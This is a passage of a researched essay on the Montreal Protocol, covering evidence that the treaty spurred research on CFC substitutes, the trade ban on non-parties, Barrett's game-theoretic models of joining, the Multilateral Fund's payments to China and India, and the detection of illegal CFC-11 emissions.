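Dugoua (2025) made the first quantitative test of whether the treaty led to new research. She searched American patents and journal articles in the ScienceDirect database for every name of the 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The numbers of patents and articles mentioning these molecules were low and roughly flat before 1987, and both rose steeply afterwards.

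Research on chemicals in general might have been growing, so she needed a comparison group. She used hazardous air pollutants, a set of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. From these she chose the 28 whose numbers had followed the trend most similar to that of the CFC substitutes before 1987. She also used software that identifies the subjects of a text to allow for differences in how industry used the chemicals. She measured the treaty's effect as the rise for CFC substitutes minus the rise for the comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences.

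For an alternative estimate, she used the synthetic control method, comparing the 14 substitutes as a group with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the group's history before the treaty.

| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Extra papers a year, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, for each substitute | 21 (almost +400%) | 13 (+576%) |
| Synthetic control, for all 14 together | 84 (+135%) | 49 (+177%) |

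The first method gives larger effects partly because it counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions, and about 40% of the patents mention more than one. The second method avoids this repeated counting, so its figures are probably safer to quote. Even by that method, patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua also tested the theory that companies had kept finished substitutes secret. If they had, they would have rushed to patent them before competitors did once the treaty created a market, and applications should have jumped within months. She found a gradual rise instead. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied applied for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies, but most of their patents came later. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of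 the patents.

Dugoua's results are strong evidence that research took off after 1987, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it. The ozone hole, the March 1988 finding that CFCs were to blame and DuPont's promise to leave the market could all have encouraged research on CFC substitutes but not on the comparison chemicals. Dugoua partly addresses this by looking at substitutes with only industrial uses, where pressure from consumers should have mattered little, and finds that research rose sharply for almost all of them. That doesn't rule out the possibility that companies were responding to American regulation they expected. She also says that her estimates include the effect of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that followed.

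Patents that mention a molecule are also an imperfect measure of progress in replacing CFCs. The most cited patents in her data concern medicines, such as aerosol sprays for asthma.

Probably, some substitutes were ready and the treaty helped to bring forward the rest. Companies could make their first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently or switching to HCFC-22 in some foams. A full phase-out needed products that were not yet on the market, especially for refrigeration and air conditioning.

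This suggests a reason to start with a modest treaty. Economic models of environmental agreements, notably Scott Barrett's, predict that many countries will join only when cuts are so cheap that they would have made most of them anyway. Those models usually assume that the cost of cutting stays the same. Suppose governments value each half of a phase-out at $60 million, and in 1987 the first half costs $10 million and the second $100 million. They will agree only to the first half. But if the research that companies do to comply lowers the cost of the second half to $40 million, governments will agree to that too a few years later. Dugoua thinks this is roughly how a 50% cut in 1987 became a full phase-out in 1990. Companies had to expect governments to enforce the limits, because otherwise they would have had no reason to do the research.

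### Electronics manufacturers find their own replacement

Electronics makers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. According to Smith, no substitute was available when governments signed the treaty. AT&T announced a solvent derived from citrus fruit soon afterwards, and other companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed how they soldered the boards so that they no longer needed cleaning.

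DuPont had expected these customers to wait for its new chemical. An environmental manager at a large electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe why they did not: "The writing was on the wall." The company preferred to change at its own pace. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

AT&T, IBM, Northern Telecom and other companies also formed a cooperative with EPA to exchange methods. They published free guidebooks and held workshops instead of treating the knowledge as a commercial advantage. Sharing it was easier for them than for DuPont because they sold telephones and computers, not solvents.

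The example supports the view that regulation prompted the development of substitutes. It also shows a limit of counting patents on 14 molecules, since a patent on a process that needs no solvent may not mention any of them. The users knew more about their own factories than DuPont did, which shows that a producer can badly misjudge how hard its product will be to replace, even when it has no reason to exaggerate.

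### Profit, science and the 1988 promise

In February 1988, a group of senators wrote to DuPont asking it to stop making CFCs, and the company answered that severe cuts would be unwarranted and irresponsible. In March, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont stop production, and in less than a week its senior managers agreed and announced a complete phase-out.

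The company said it had simply followed the science. One executive told Congress nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. The speed of the reversal makes this partly believable, because DuPont's commercial position can't have changed much between February and March. But by then the company had spent almost two years preparing for a market in substitutes. Mike Harris of ICI saw no major shift in the announcement and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

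Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont was mainly pursuing its economic interests, though the politics of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation also influenced it. The commercial motive alone does not explain why DuPont changed its position, because the company had the same research strength and the same unprofitable CFC business in 1981, when it abandoned substitutes and fought controls. By 1986, the ozone hole and the prospect of American limits had made that business look much less secure. The prospect of profit better explains the kind of regulation DuPont wanted, which was a worldwide limit with enough time to develop its new products.

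Reputation probably also mattered. Only 0.9% of DuPont's employees worked on CFCs, and a fight over the chemicals could have damaged the company's standing with customers and regulators in all its other businesses. The vice-president for external affairs urged his colleagues to announce the phase-out before a competitor did, so that DuPont would get most of the public credit.

Legal liability was probably not DuPont's main concern, though some accounts give it more weight. DuPont had said since 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if the evidence showed harm, so continuing to sell them after the panel's report could have looked bad in court. But neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Smith reports that fear of lawsuits shaped the decision, and DuPont kept making CFCs into the mid-1990s, partly because governments and customers asked it to.

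The treaty was less profitable for DuPont than the company had hoped. Customers found ways to do without its chemicals, and Congress limited HCFCs, which DuPont had expected to meet as much as 40% of the former demand for CFCs. DuPont had nevertheless come to support a faster phase-out. In 1991, its executives encouraged EPA to bring forward the American deadline, which President George H. W. Bush later moved from 2000 to the end of 1995. By then, a slow phase-out threatened DuPont's investment in substitutes, since customers who could still buy CFCs had less reason to switch.

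## The ban on trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol

CFC makers could accept a limit that also bound their rivals, but the 1987 treaty could bind only companies in states that joined. A factory elsewhere could have kept making CFCs and sold them to DuPont's or ICI's old customers. Article 4 cut off such sales by restricting trade with non-parties. It also gave non-parties a reason to join, because they lost free trade in these chemicals with each country that joined.

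### What Article 4 banned

In the original wording of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, most deadlines ran from the treaty's entry into force on 1 January 1989. The parties later tightened several clauses.

| Paragraph | Trade with non-parties | 1987 text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports of controlled chemicals | Ban within a year | Ban began on 1 January 1990 |
| 2 | Exports of controlled chemicals | Ban from 1993, for Article 5 countries only | Ban from 1993 for all parties |
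| 3 | Imports of products containing them | List within three years, then a ban | List adopted in 1991, ban from 1993 |
| 4 | Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | Parties decided in 1993 that it was not |
| 5–6 | Exports of technology for making or using them | Discourage these, and give no new subsidies or credit for exports that help production | No outright ban |
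| 8 | Trade with non-parties that comply anyway | Imports allowed | Exports allowed too |

The 1987 text let developed countries export CFCs to non-parties but discouraged them from doing so. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract those exports when calculating its consumption, according to the text printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). Suppose a country made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-party. Its consumption would have been 70 tonnes in 1992 and 100 tonnes in 1993. With a limit of 80 tonnes, it would have had to cut production by 20 tonnes, and any sale to a non-party would have left less for its own customers. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this rule with a ban on such exports by every party.

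The two bans on chemicals hurt different countries. A non-party with its own CFC factories lost export markets, while a non-party without any lost its suppliers, since the largest producers were all in countries that joined. A country that made enough for its own needs and exported little had the least to lose.

Without the ban on products, a manufacturer could have moved to a country outside the protocol, filled its refrigerators with CFCs there and shipped them back. In 1991 the parties adopted a list of products covered by the ban, which included refrigerators, air conditioners for cars and buildings, spray cans, fire extinguishers and insulation boards. A party that objected to the list did not have to apply it. The European Community wrote the ban into its own law and gave customs officers the products' tariff codes.

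The technology clauses were weaker. Parties had to discourage the export of know-how and could not subsidise or insure the export of a CFC plant, but Article 4 did not stop a private company from selling one without government help. This probably mattered little, because several developing countries already made CFCs. Paragraph 7 exempted equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives, so a non-party could still buy what it needed to stop using them.

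Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, a non-party could escape the bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and it supplied data as evidence. It also had to comply with Article 4 itself, which meant refusing to trade in these goods with other non-parties. Otherwise, those countries could have used it to reach the parties' markets.

The parties extended the bans as they added chemicals. Paragraph 9 of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's current version of *Article 4* counts a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A government that had joined in 1987 could therefore still face a trade ban if it refused a later amendment. In 1993, the parties asked their technical panel to study whether it was feasible to extend the trade measures to HCFCs and to methyl bromide, a pesticide, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision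 V/20*. The ban on trade in HCFCs with non-parties took effect only in 2004.

### Why products made with CFCs escaped

An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 contains none and looks the same as one cleaned with water. To enforce a ban on such products, customs officers would have needed to know how each foreign factory made them.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records that the parties accepted in 1993 that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the technical panel to review the question at regular intervals. They never adopted one. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) adds that they turned out not to need it. By 1993, the large electronics companies were already giving up CFC-113, so the ban would have applied to fewer and fewer products.

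The clause may still have had some effect, because until the end of 1993 electronics exporters in non-party countries could not rule out a ban. For them, paragraph 4 was potentially the most damaging part of Article 4, since almost all their products contained circuit boards.

### World trade rules

Most of the countries concerned also belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that later became part of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A GATT member may not normally treat the same product differently depending on which member it comes from. The trade ban in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required such different treatment. Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, considers it fairly obvious that the ban breached the principle of non-discrimination.

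The GATT has exceptions, however. DeSombre, in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*, describes the two main environmental ones, both in Article XX. One covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal, or plant life or health". The other covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the country imposing them also restricts its own production or consumption. The ozone negotiators seem to have believed that these exceptions were enough. By most accounts, they consulted a lawyer from the GATT's secretariat, who thought that Article XX could cover the ban. Their exemption for non-parties that complied with the protocol also helped, because it tied the ban to what a country did about CFCs, not only to whether it had signed.

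A ban on products made with CFCs would have been harder to defend. In 1991 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against American import bans on tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins. The tuna was no different from other tuna, just as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs is no different from any other. DeSombre notes that both panels suggested the United States should have tried a multilateral approach first, so a ban under a widely supported treaty might have fared better. In 1996, the WTO's committee on trade and environment was divided over whether the method of production should matter.

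Nobody has tested Article 4 in a trade dispute. A government could not easily complain about restrictions it had agreed to, and the number of non-parties was shrinking. DeSombre also points out that a sanction can breach trade law only once a government imposes it, so a threat that succeeds without being carried out is not a breach.

### How a ban changes the decision to join

Barrett separates the decision to cut emissions from the decision to join a treaty. Even if cutting CFCs is a prisoner's dilemma, trade restrictions can turn joining into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do and to stay out otherwise.

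A simple version of his theory compares what a state gains and loses by joining. It joins if

b + t + s(k) ≥ c

where b is the benefit it gets from its own cuts, t is any payment it receives, s(k) is the trade loss it avoids when k other states are already in, and c is the cost of complying. The benefit of other states' cuts does not appear, because a state enjoys that whether it joins or not.

Suppose there are ten identical states, and each state's cuts cost it c = 10 and give every state a benefit of b = 4. If all ten join, each gets 40 in benefits for a cost of 10. But without payments or a trade ban, none of them joins, because a state that joins bears a cost of 10 for a benefit of 4. Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 1 for every member, so its loss with k members is s(k) = k.

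| Other states already in | Net gain from joining, no payment | Net gain from joining, payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 9 | +3 | +5 |

A state does better by joining once six others have joined. Membership is therefore stable either when no state has joined, because none wants to be first, or when every state has, because none wants to leave. A treaty that starts with only five members does not last, since each member has just four others with it and does better by leaving. A payment of 2 lowers the threshold from six others to four, so fewer states have to join before the rest follow. The payment can be much smaller than the gap between b and c.

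The restrictions also hurt members, because they lose trade with the states still outside. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on a 2016 version of Barrett's model include this loss. If each member loses 1 for every outsider, a state that joins when six others are in avoids a loss of 6 but takes on a loss of 3 from the three states that remain outside. The net gain of 3 is too small to make joining worthwhile. The threshold for joining rises to eight other members, so a trade ban is less useful when most of the world is still outside it.

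Universal membership is only one of the two stable outcomes, and the ban can't bring it about unless something else gets enough states to join. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit of this kind produces a coordination game "at best".

On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it would have joined with no other members and no trade ban. Suppose six of the ten states are in that position because they value their own cuts at 12 instead of 4. They join regardless, and the other four then join because six states are already members. Sunstein's explanation, self-interest, can therefore account for the early members, and Barrett's, the trade ban, for some of the later ones.

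The treaty also protected the first states to join. It entered into force only once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no government risked binding its own industry while most of the market stayed unregulated. The rule also meant that the ban would cover a large share of world trade from its first day. In the example all states are the same size, but an exporter of refrigerators cared far more about whether the United States and Western Europe were members than about the number of members.

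### When a threat to stop trading is believable

A government that stops buying from another country usually hurts itself as well, because its consumers pay more and its exporters lose sales. If treaty members would be worse off carrying out the threat, a non-party can ignore it. This is why, as Barrett notes, punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. The same problem leads to a result he calls depressing in his earlier article. When countries have more to gain from cooperating, deterring free riding often takes a stronger penalty, which they are less likely to impose.

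Leakage undermines the cuts of a country acting alone, but it can make a group's threat to ban trade with outsiders believable. Suppose the members save $50 million a year by buying refrigerators from a non-party instead of making them at home. Banning these imports would lose them that $50 million. Suppose also that continued trade would allow the non-party to expand its use of CFCs, causing the members $80 million in damage from extra ozone loss. The ban then leaves the members $30 million better off, so they have a reason to impose it.

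This example leaves out the producers whose output was capped, who would have lobbied for the ban to keep out cheap imports even if the environmental gain had been small. Concern about competitiveness, which is usually an obstacle to a treaty, helped to enforce this one.

Article 4 was also narrow. It covered a cheap bulk chemical that the parties could already make themselves and a list of products they could buy from one another, so applying it cost them little. Under the article, each party "shall ban" the trade. This made enforcement a legal duty, so governments did not have to agree on a punishment each time a country stayed out.

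The ban's narrow scope made it easier to carry out, but also limited the pressure it put on some countries. A country with a large home market and its own factories could have kept making CFC refrigerators for its own people indefinitely. India and China were in roughly this position, and they held out for payments. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) argues that the payments also made the threat more legitimate. With them, a poor country that joined was no worse off than it would have been without a treaty, while the ban made it worse off if it stayed out.

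Other models give less encouraging results. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer from its use. Members of an agreement threaten to stop trading with free riders. Depending on how different the groups were, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases, it would have held together an agreement that otherwise collapsed, but the threat was not credible because members would not have benefited from carrying it out. Payments between members could sometimes make it credible.

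Another objection is that sanctions may weaken the bargaining position of the countries that care most about an environmental issue. According to *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy*, sanctions can impede cooperation because they make it cheaper for such a country to act alone. If its rivals know that it will cut emissions anyway, they have less reason to offer anything in return. This seems to matter less for ozone than for other issues, because the United States already had strong reasons to act alone and still got a treaty.

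### Did the ban bring countries in?

Barrett says the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions and that the threat was enough to change behaviour. This is slightly misleading, since the import bans did become law and applied to any country outside the protocol. He presumably means that so few countries stayed out that the bans blocked little trade. His theory predicts this, because an effective threat does not have to be carried out.

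The fact that no countries were left to punish does not show that the threat of trade bans worked. Every country might have joined anyway, because substitutes were becoming cheap or because the ozone hole had frightened its voters. Testing whether the threat mattered requires looking at the countries that had the most trade to lose.

DeSombre, citing research by the trade-policy analyst Duncan Brack, writes that the loss of trade advantages has persuaded some states to join environmental agreements. South Korea is the usual example for ozone. It exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, and had begun making its own CFCs. It stayed out in 1987 but joined in February 1992, the year before the ban on listed products took effect. The timing is consistent with a government protecting its exports. But many developing countries joined in the early 1990s, after the parties had set up a fund and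 agreed on a full phase-out, so the date on its own is weak evidence that the ban persuaded South Korea. Even without a trade ban, a full phase-out in the rich countries would have threatened South Korean exporters, because their customers would demand CFC-free products.

Taiwan is a more interesting case because it could not join. It is not a member of the United Nations, and other governments generally do not accept it as a party to UN treaties. It nevertheless adopted limits modelled on the treaty's. Taiwan had no vote at the parties' meetings and no claim on their fund, which leaves fewer explanations for its behaviour. It relied heavily on exports, and paragraph 8 in principle allowed trade with a non-party that complied. Taiwan may also have wanted to show that it was responsible internationally, as it has done in other fields. Still, this is probably the best single piece of evidence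 that the ban influenced a government to which the treaty's other incentives did not apply.

Statistical evidence is thin, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) note in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* that there are few rigorous studies of the treaty. They used a World Bank database of regional trade agreements to study how quickly countries ratified the treaty's amendments, and identified 44 agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals or on compliance with the Montreal Protocol. The first two, the North American Free Trade Agreement and one among countries in eastern and southern Africa, took effect in 1994.

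Countries in trade agreements with such clauses ratified the amendments sooner, and even trade agreements without them raised the chance that a country would ratify in a given year. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments did not want to endanger what they had gained from freer trade. That fits Barrett's theory. Under paragraph 9, a country that rejected an amendment became a non-party for the chemicals the amendment covered, so a country with more trade had more to lose by rejecting it.

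However, the study does not measure the effect of Article 4 itself, because all parties faced it and there was no comparison group without it. The study also covers amendments, not the original decision to join, where Barrett thinks the threat mattered most. Governments that sign many trade agreements may simply be quicker to ratify treaties of every kind.

Lundberg and colleagues also report a finding that makes the role of punishment less clear. New trade agreements tended to increase the use of ozone-depleting chemicals relative to the Montreal Protocol's limits, though most countries stayed within them. Clauses on ozone offset the increase, but they worked about as well when a government could not enforce them through the trade agreement's own dispute process. The researchers think a link to the Protocol, which is itself binding, was enough. Another possible explanation is that the clauses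 reflected what governments already intended to do.

The ban probably did bring some exporters in sooner, particularly those that sold refrigerators and air conditioners to rich countries. There is much less reason to think it would have brought in large countries with mostly domestic markets. The ban may also have discouraged companies from moving production to non-parties, an effect that no study of ratification could detect. A company choosing where to build a factory in 1988 knew that goods from a non-party might soon be shut out of its main markets. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* describes this as one of the treaty's strengths, since it kept industries from moving abroad while still selling to the parties. If few companies tried to move, there was little leakage to record.

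### Russia misses the deadline

Barrett argues that a penalty strong enough to keep countries in a treaty will also be strong enough to make them comply with it. The worst a member can do is produce as much as it would have outside the treaty, so if the other members are willing to punish a country for leaving, they should be willing to punish the same behaviour by a country that stays. Smaller breaches need only smaller penalties. But Article 4 applied only to non-parties, and the 1987 treaty left the penalties for breaking its rules to later negotiation.

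Russia tested this in 1995, when it told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by the start of 1996, the deadline for developed countries. The Soviet Union had accepted the treaty as a developed country, so Russia had to meet that deadline and could not draw on the fund for developing countries. Its economy had shrunk sharply since the Soviet collapse. Smugglers were also selling some of the output of its large CFC factories in the United States and Western Europe, where new CFCs were becoming scarce and expensive.

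In December 1995, the parties responded by supporting funding for Russia from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, on condition that Russia reported on its progress. They also restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, largely to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the other parties adopted them.

The export limits were meant to protect the market for substitutes as well as to punish Russia. Russia could miss its deadline without ruining that market elsewhere, as long as its CFCs stayed in the region. Two years later, the parties turned part of this approach into a general rule. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A*, a party that still produces a chemical for its own use after its deadline, despite taking all practicable steps to stop, may not export used or recycled supplies of it except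 for destruction. The rule probably targets recycled chemicals because inspectors cannot easily tell new CFCs from old, which lets traders pass off new ones as recycled.

Barrett credits the outcome to the threat of trade restrictions, which he describes as more implicit than explicit. This gives too little weight to foreign aid. Russia ended its CFC production only at the end of 2000, almost five years late, after foreign governments had helped pay to shut its factories. Without that aid, the threat might have pushed Russia out of the treaty, where it could have sold to smugglers with even less supervision. The threat still mattered, because aid alone would have financed the closures while Russian CFCs continued to undercut substitutes in other countries.

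## The Multilateral Fund and the entry of China and India

The trade ban put little pressure on China and India, which had their own CFC factories and large home markets, and neither signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They joined within five years, after the richer members promised them money through a new Multilateral Fund.

### Why China and India stayed out

The Chinese and Indian governments thought the treaty unfair because rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and could still use more CFCs per person than developing countries. The United States used about 306,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, or almost 1.3 kilograms per person, and the full 50% cut would still have left it about 0.6 kilograms per person. A developing country lost its right to delay the limits if its use reached 0.3 kilograms per person.

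China and India also wanted refrigerators. Chinese factories made about 50,000 in 1980 and more than seven million in 1988, nearly all with CFCs. Western companies owned most of the know-how for substitutes, so giving up CFCs could have meant buying a more expensive chemical from DuPont or ICI. The 1987 text called for richer members to "facilitate" aid and access to technology, but didn't specify an amount of money.

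China and India had about 1.9 billion people. If they had joined in 1987 and used the full 0.3 kilograms per person that the treaty allowed, they would have consumed 570,000 tonnes a year. World consumption was then about 1.1 million tonnes, and halving the rich countries' use would have saved roughly 450,000. Growth within the treaty's rules could therefore have cancelled the whole cut, and the treaty did not limit consumption in countries that stayed outside it.

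That ceiling was the worst case. In 1995–1997, before any limit applied to them, the two countries together used about 65,000 tonnes a year, a ninth of the ceiling. But by then the Fund was already paying factories to convert, and most Chinese and Indian families still had no refrigerator. The danger in the 1990s was smaller than the ceiling suggests, but it was probably real over several decades.

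China proposed an international ozone fund in 1989. India wanted the treaty to guarantee technology transfer and to make developing countries' obligations depend on receiving it. Both countries insisted on money beyond existing aid and on a say in how to spend it.

### The London bargain of 1990

Governments settled these demands in London in June 1990, at the meeting that turned the 50% cut into a phase-out. Developing countries kept their ten-year grace period, which now applied to the stricter schedule. They eventually had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999 at its 1995–1997 average, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

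A delay of this kind is a form of financial help, because a factory can use its old equipment until it wears out and buy a substitute after companies elsewhere have paid to test it. The delay also harms everyone else, because each CFC refrigerator sold in the meantime needs servicing with CFCs for years afterwards.

The parties gave the Fund $160 million for its first three years and reserved another $80 million, to be paid only if China and India joined. The reserve gave the two governments a visible reward for joining.

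The United States nearly blocked the Multilateral Fund. In the spring of 1990, the White House opposed any new money and said the World Bank could pay from its existing resources. The American share of 25% was small, at most $60 million over three years. Officials worried more about setting a precedent, because developing countries were likely to ask for similar help on a far larger scale in the coming climate talks.

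The EPA, members of Congress, American industry and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, pressed President George H. W. Bush to change course. The White House gave way in mid-June, about two weeks before the London decision. In return, the amended treaty says the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues.

Industry had a commercial reason to want the Fund, since converting factories have to buy new chemicals and equipment from suppliers. Its coalition was still making this argument 35 years later. In E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, the coalition's director, Kevin Fay, says international support helps promote American technology, industry and jobs around the world.

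On the figures Sunstein uses, cuts by other countries were worth about $2,200 billion to the United States. If China and India accounted for only a thousandth of that, their cuts were worth $2.2 billion, more than 35 times the highest American contribution. The White House resisted the deal despite these very good terms because it feared how much the next one would cost.

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both had said in advance what they wanted and joined soon after getting much of it. This sequence is better evidence that the payments led countries to join than South Korea's accession date is that the trade ban did. It doesn't prove that China and India would never have joined without the money, because a government that hopes for a payment has reason to sound reluctant. The ban on trade with non-parties was also about to tighten, which gave both countries another reason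 to join, since they might later want to export refrigerators.

### How the Fund prices a factory conversion

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which in practice means the cost of the new equipment a factory needs to stop using the chemical, plus any rise in running costs for a limited period, minus savings. It doesn't pay for improvements the company would have wanted anyway.

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year and uses 60 tonnes of CFCs, as the refrigerant and to blow the insulating foam. The new equipment costs $700,000, but $100,000 of that is for a larger machine that raises output. The new chemicals and parts add $2 to the cost of each refrigerator, and the Fund covers six months of this. A company from a developed country owns 20% of the factory.

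| Item | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 700,000 |
| Minus the part that raises output | −100,000 |
| Extra running costs for six months | +100,000 |
| Eligible cost | 700,000 |
| Minus the 20% foreign share | −140,000 |
| Grant | 560,000 |

The grant is $9.33 for each kilogram of CFCs the factory uses in a year. In the 1990s, the Fund's ceiling for household refrigerators was $13.76 a kilogram, so this factory would get the full amount. If the equipment had cost twice as much, the same formula would give $1.12 million, but the ceiling would limit the grant to $825,600 and the owners would have to pay the rest. The ceiling therefore gave companies some reason to look for a cheaper method.

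The Fund deducts the foreign share because it exists to help developing countries, not multinational companies. The treaty's technical panel still allows for foreign ownership when it estimates future needs. Its experts told delegates in July 2026 that they deduct 15% from manufacturing costs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), though delegates asked them to review the figure.

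Starting in the late 1990s, the Fund shifted from funding single factories to funding whole industries and countries. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. It paid in yearly instalments, each tied to an agreed limit, and outside inspectors checked that the limit was met. The Fund no longer had to judge every company's costs, and a government that missed its limit risked losing the next instalment.

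Technology was harder to buy than equipment. Indian companies complained that a Western company had asked $25 million for its process for making HFC-134a, several times what they thought it was worth. The Fund could pay for a licence, but it couldn't make a company sell one at a reasonable price.

### Who pays and who decides

Developed countries contribute to the Multilateral Fund roughly in proportion to their shares of the United Nations budget. The Fund had disbursed about $3 billion by 2017, about a quarter of it from the United States, according to NRDC's *Trump Budget Attacks Montreal Protocol, Reagan's Crown Jewel*.

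By then, the Fund's projects had ended roughly 290,000 tonnes a year of consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals and 200,000 tonnes of production, with each chemical weighted by the harm it does to ozone. Dividing the money by consumption alone gives about $10,000 a tonne. Including production lowers the figure to about $6,000, but some of that production supplied the same consumption, so the higher figure is safer. This was a one-time payment to end a use that would otherwise have continued every year.

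Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the Fund's Executive Committee, which normally decides by consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set conditions or award money without support from the other group. At the World Bank, voting power depends largely on a country's financial stake. China and India would probably have trusted the Fund much less if it had used that system.

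The London Amendment also ties developing countries' obligations to aid, stating that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" financial help and the transfer of technology. A developing country that can't meet a limit because the help has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat, and the parties must then decide what to do. Until they meet, they can't use the non-compliance procedure against that country. This falls short of the automatic release that India wanted, but it gives recipients some protection if donors don't pay.

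The link between funding and recipients' compliance is somewhat loose. *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a group that campaigns against environmental crime, reports that 12 countries asked for funding without having submitted their data for 2025. Five others used more HCFCs in 2025 than the treaty allowed. Four of the five have an agreed plan to end their use, but the Central African Republic, which was 54% over its limit, has none and is unlikely to propose one before 2027.

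### Unreported CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010, every party had reported ending almost all CFC production. CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam, still leaked from old buildings and refrigerators, but its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. The demolition of old buildings could not easily account for this increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

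Campaigners and reporters then approached Chinese foam makers, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. These admissions showed that somebody was making it illegally, but not in what quantity.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues answered part of that question in 2019. They used measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in southern Japan, where readings spike when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. They used computer models of the weather to trace where the air had been and find the pattern of emissions that best reproduced the spikes. They estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because the stations detect little from western China or most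 other parts of the world.

China responded with inspections and shut down some illegal production. It also tightened monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and in 2020 a court jailed the manager of a foam company. Studies published in 2021 found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The timing strongly suggests that enforcement worked once other countries knew about the problem.

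The Fund had paid China to close its known CFC factories, and China seems to have really closed them. But a grant covers extra running costs only for a short time, and the cheaper chemical is still tempting afterward. The factory in the example would have to pay the extra $200,000 a year itself once its six months of support ended. The temptation grew for foam makers in the 2010s because China was also starting to limit HCFC-141b, which many of them used in place of CFC-11. A small workshop that had never dealt with the Fund had no grant to lose by using CFC-11.

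The Fund could not easily take money back, because it had paid China years earlier to end CFC production. It could threaten to withhold later payments to China for phasing out HCFCs, which gave the government a reason to act, though China probably also cared about its reputation. The payments had bought the closure of an industry and the government's promise to keep it closed, but air sampling showed that the promise was not being kept everywhere.

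Such sampling works well for CFC-11 because the gas stays in the air for about 50 years, has no natural source and spreads around the world. Locating a source is harder, and much of the global South has no suitable station nearby. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new stations but could not agree on how host countries would run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed another gas, HFC-23, because the emissions scientists infer from the air persistently exceed those reported. They decided to encourage governments to share measurements voluntarily and to request more analysis.

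### Did the Fund overpay?

In the example of the ten identical states, a state that pays 10 to comply, gains 4 from its own cuts and avoids a trade loss of 3 would join for a payment of 3. The Fund's rule would pay the full 10, because it doesn't subtract the country's own benefit or the trade loss it avoids. By this measure, the rule makes the Fund overpay almost every country it supports.

Paying less would have required the donors to know how much each government valued the ozone layer, and every government would have had a reason to claim it didn't care. A rule based on the cost of equipment is easier to check. It also fit the recipients' argument that they should not pay to repair damage done by others. Since the Fund was cheap compared with the benefits, a generous rule that brought in everyone was probably better than a precise one that took ten more years to negotiate.

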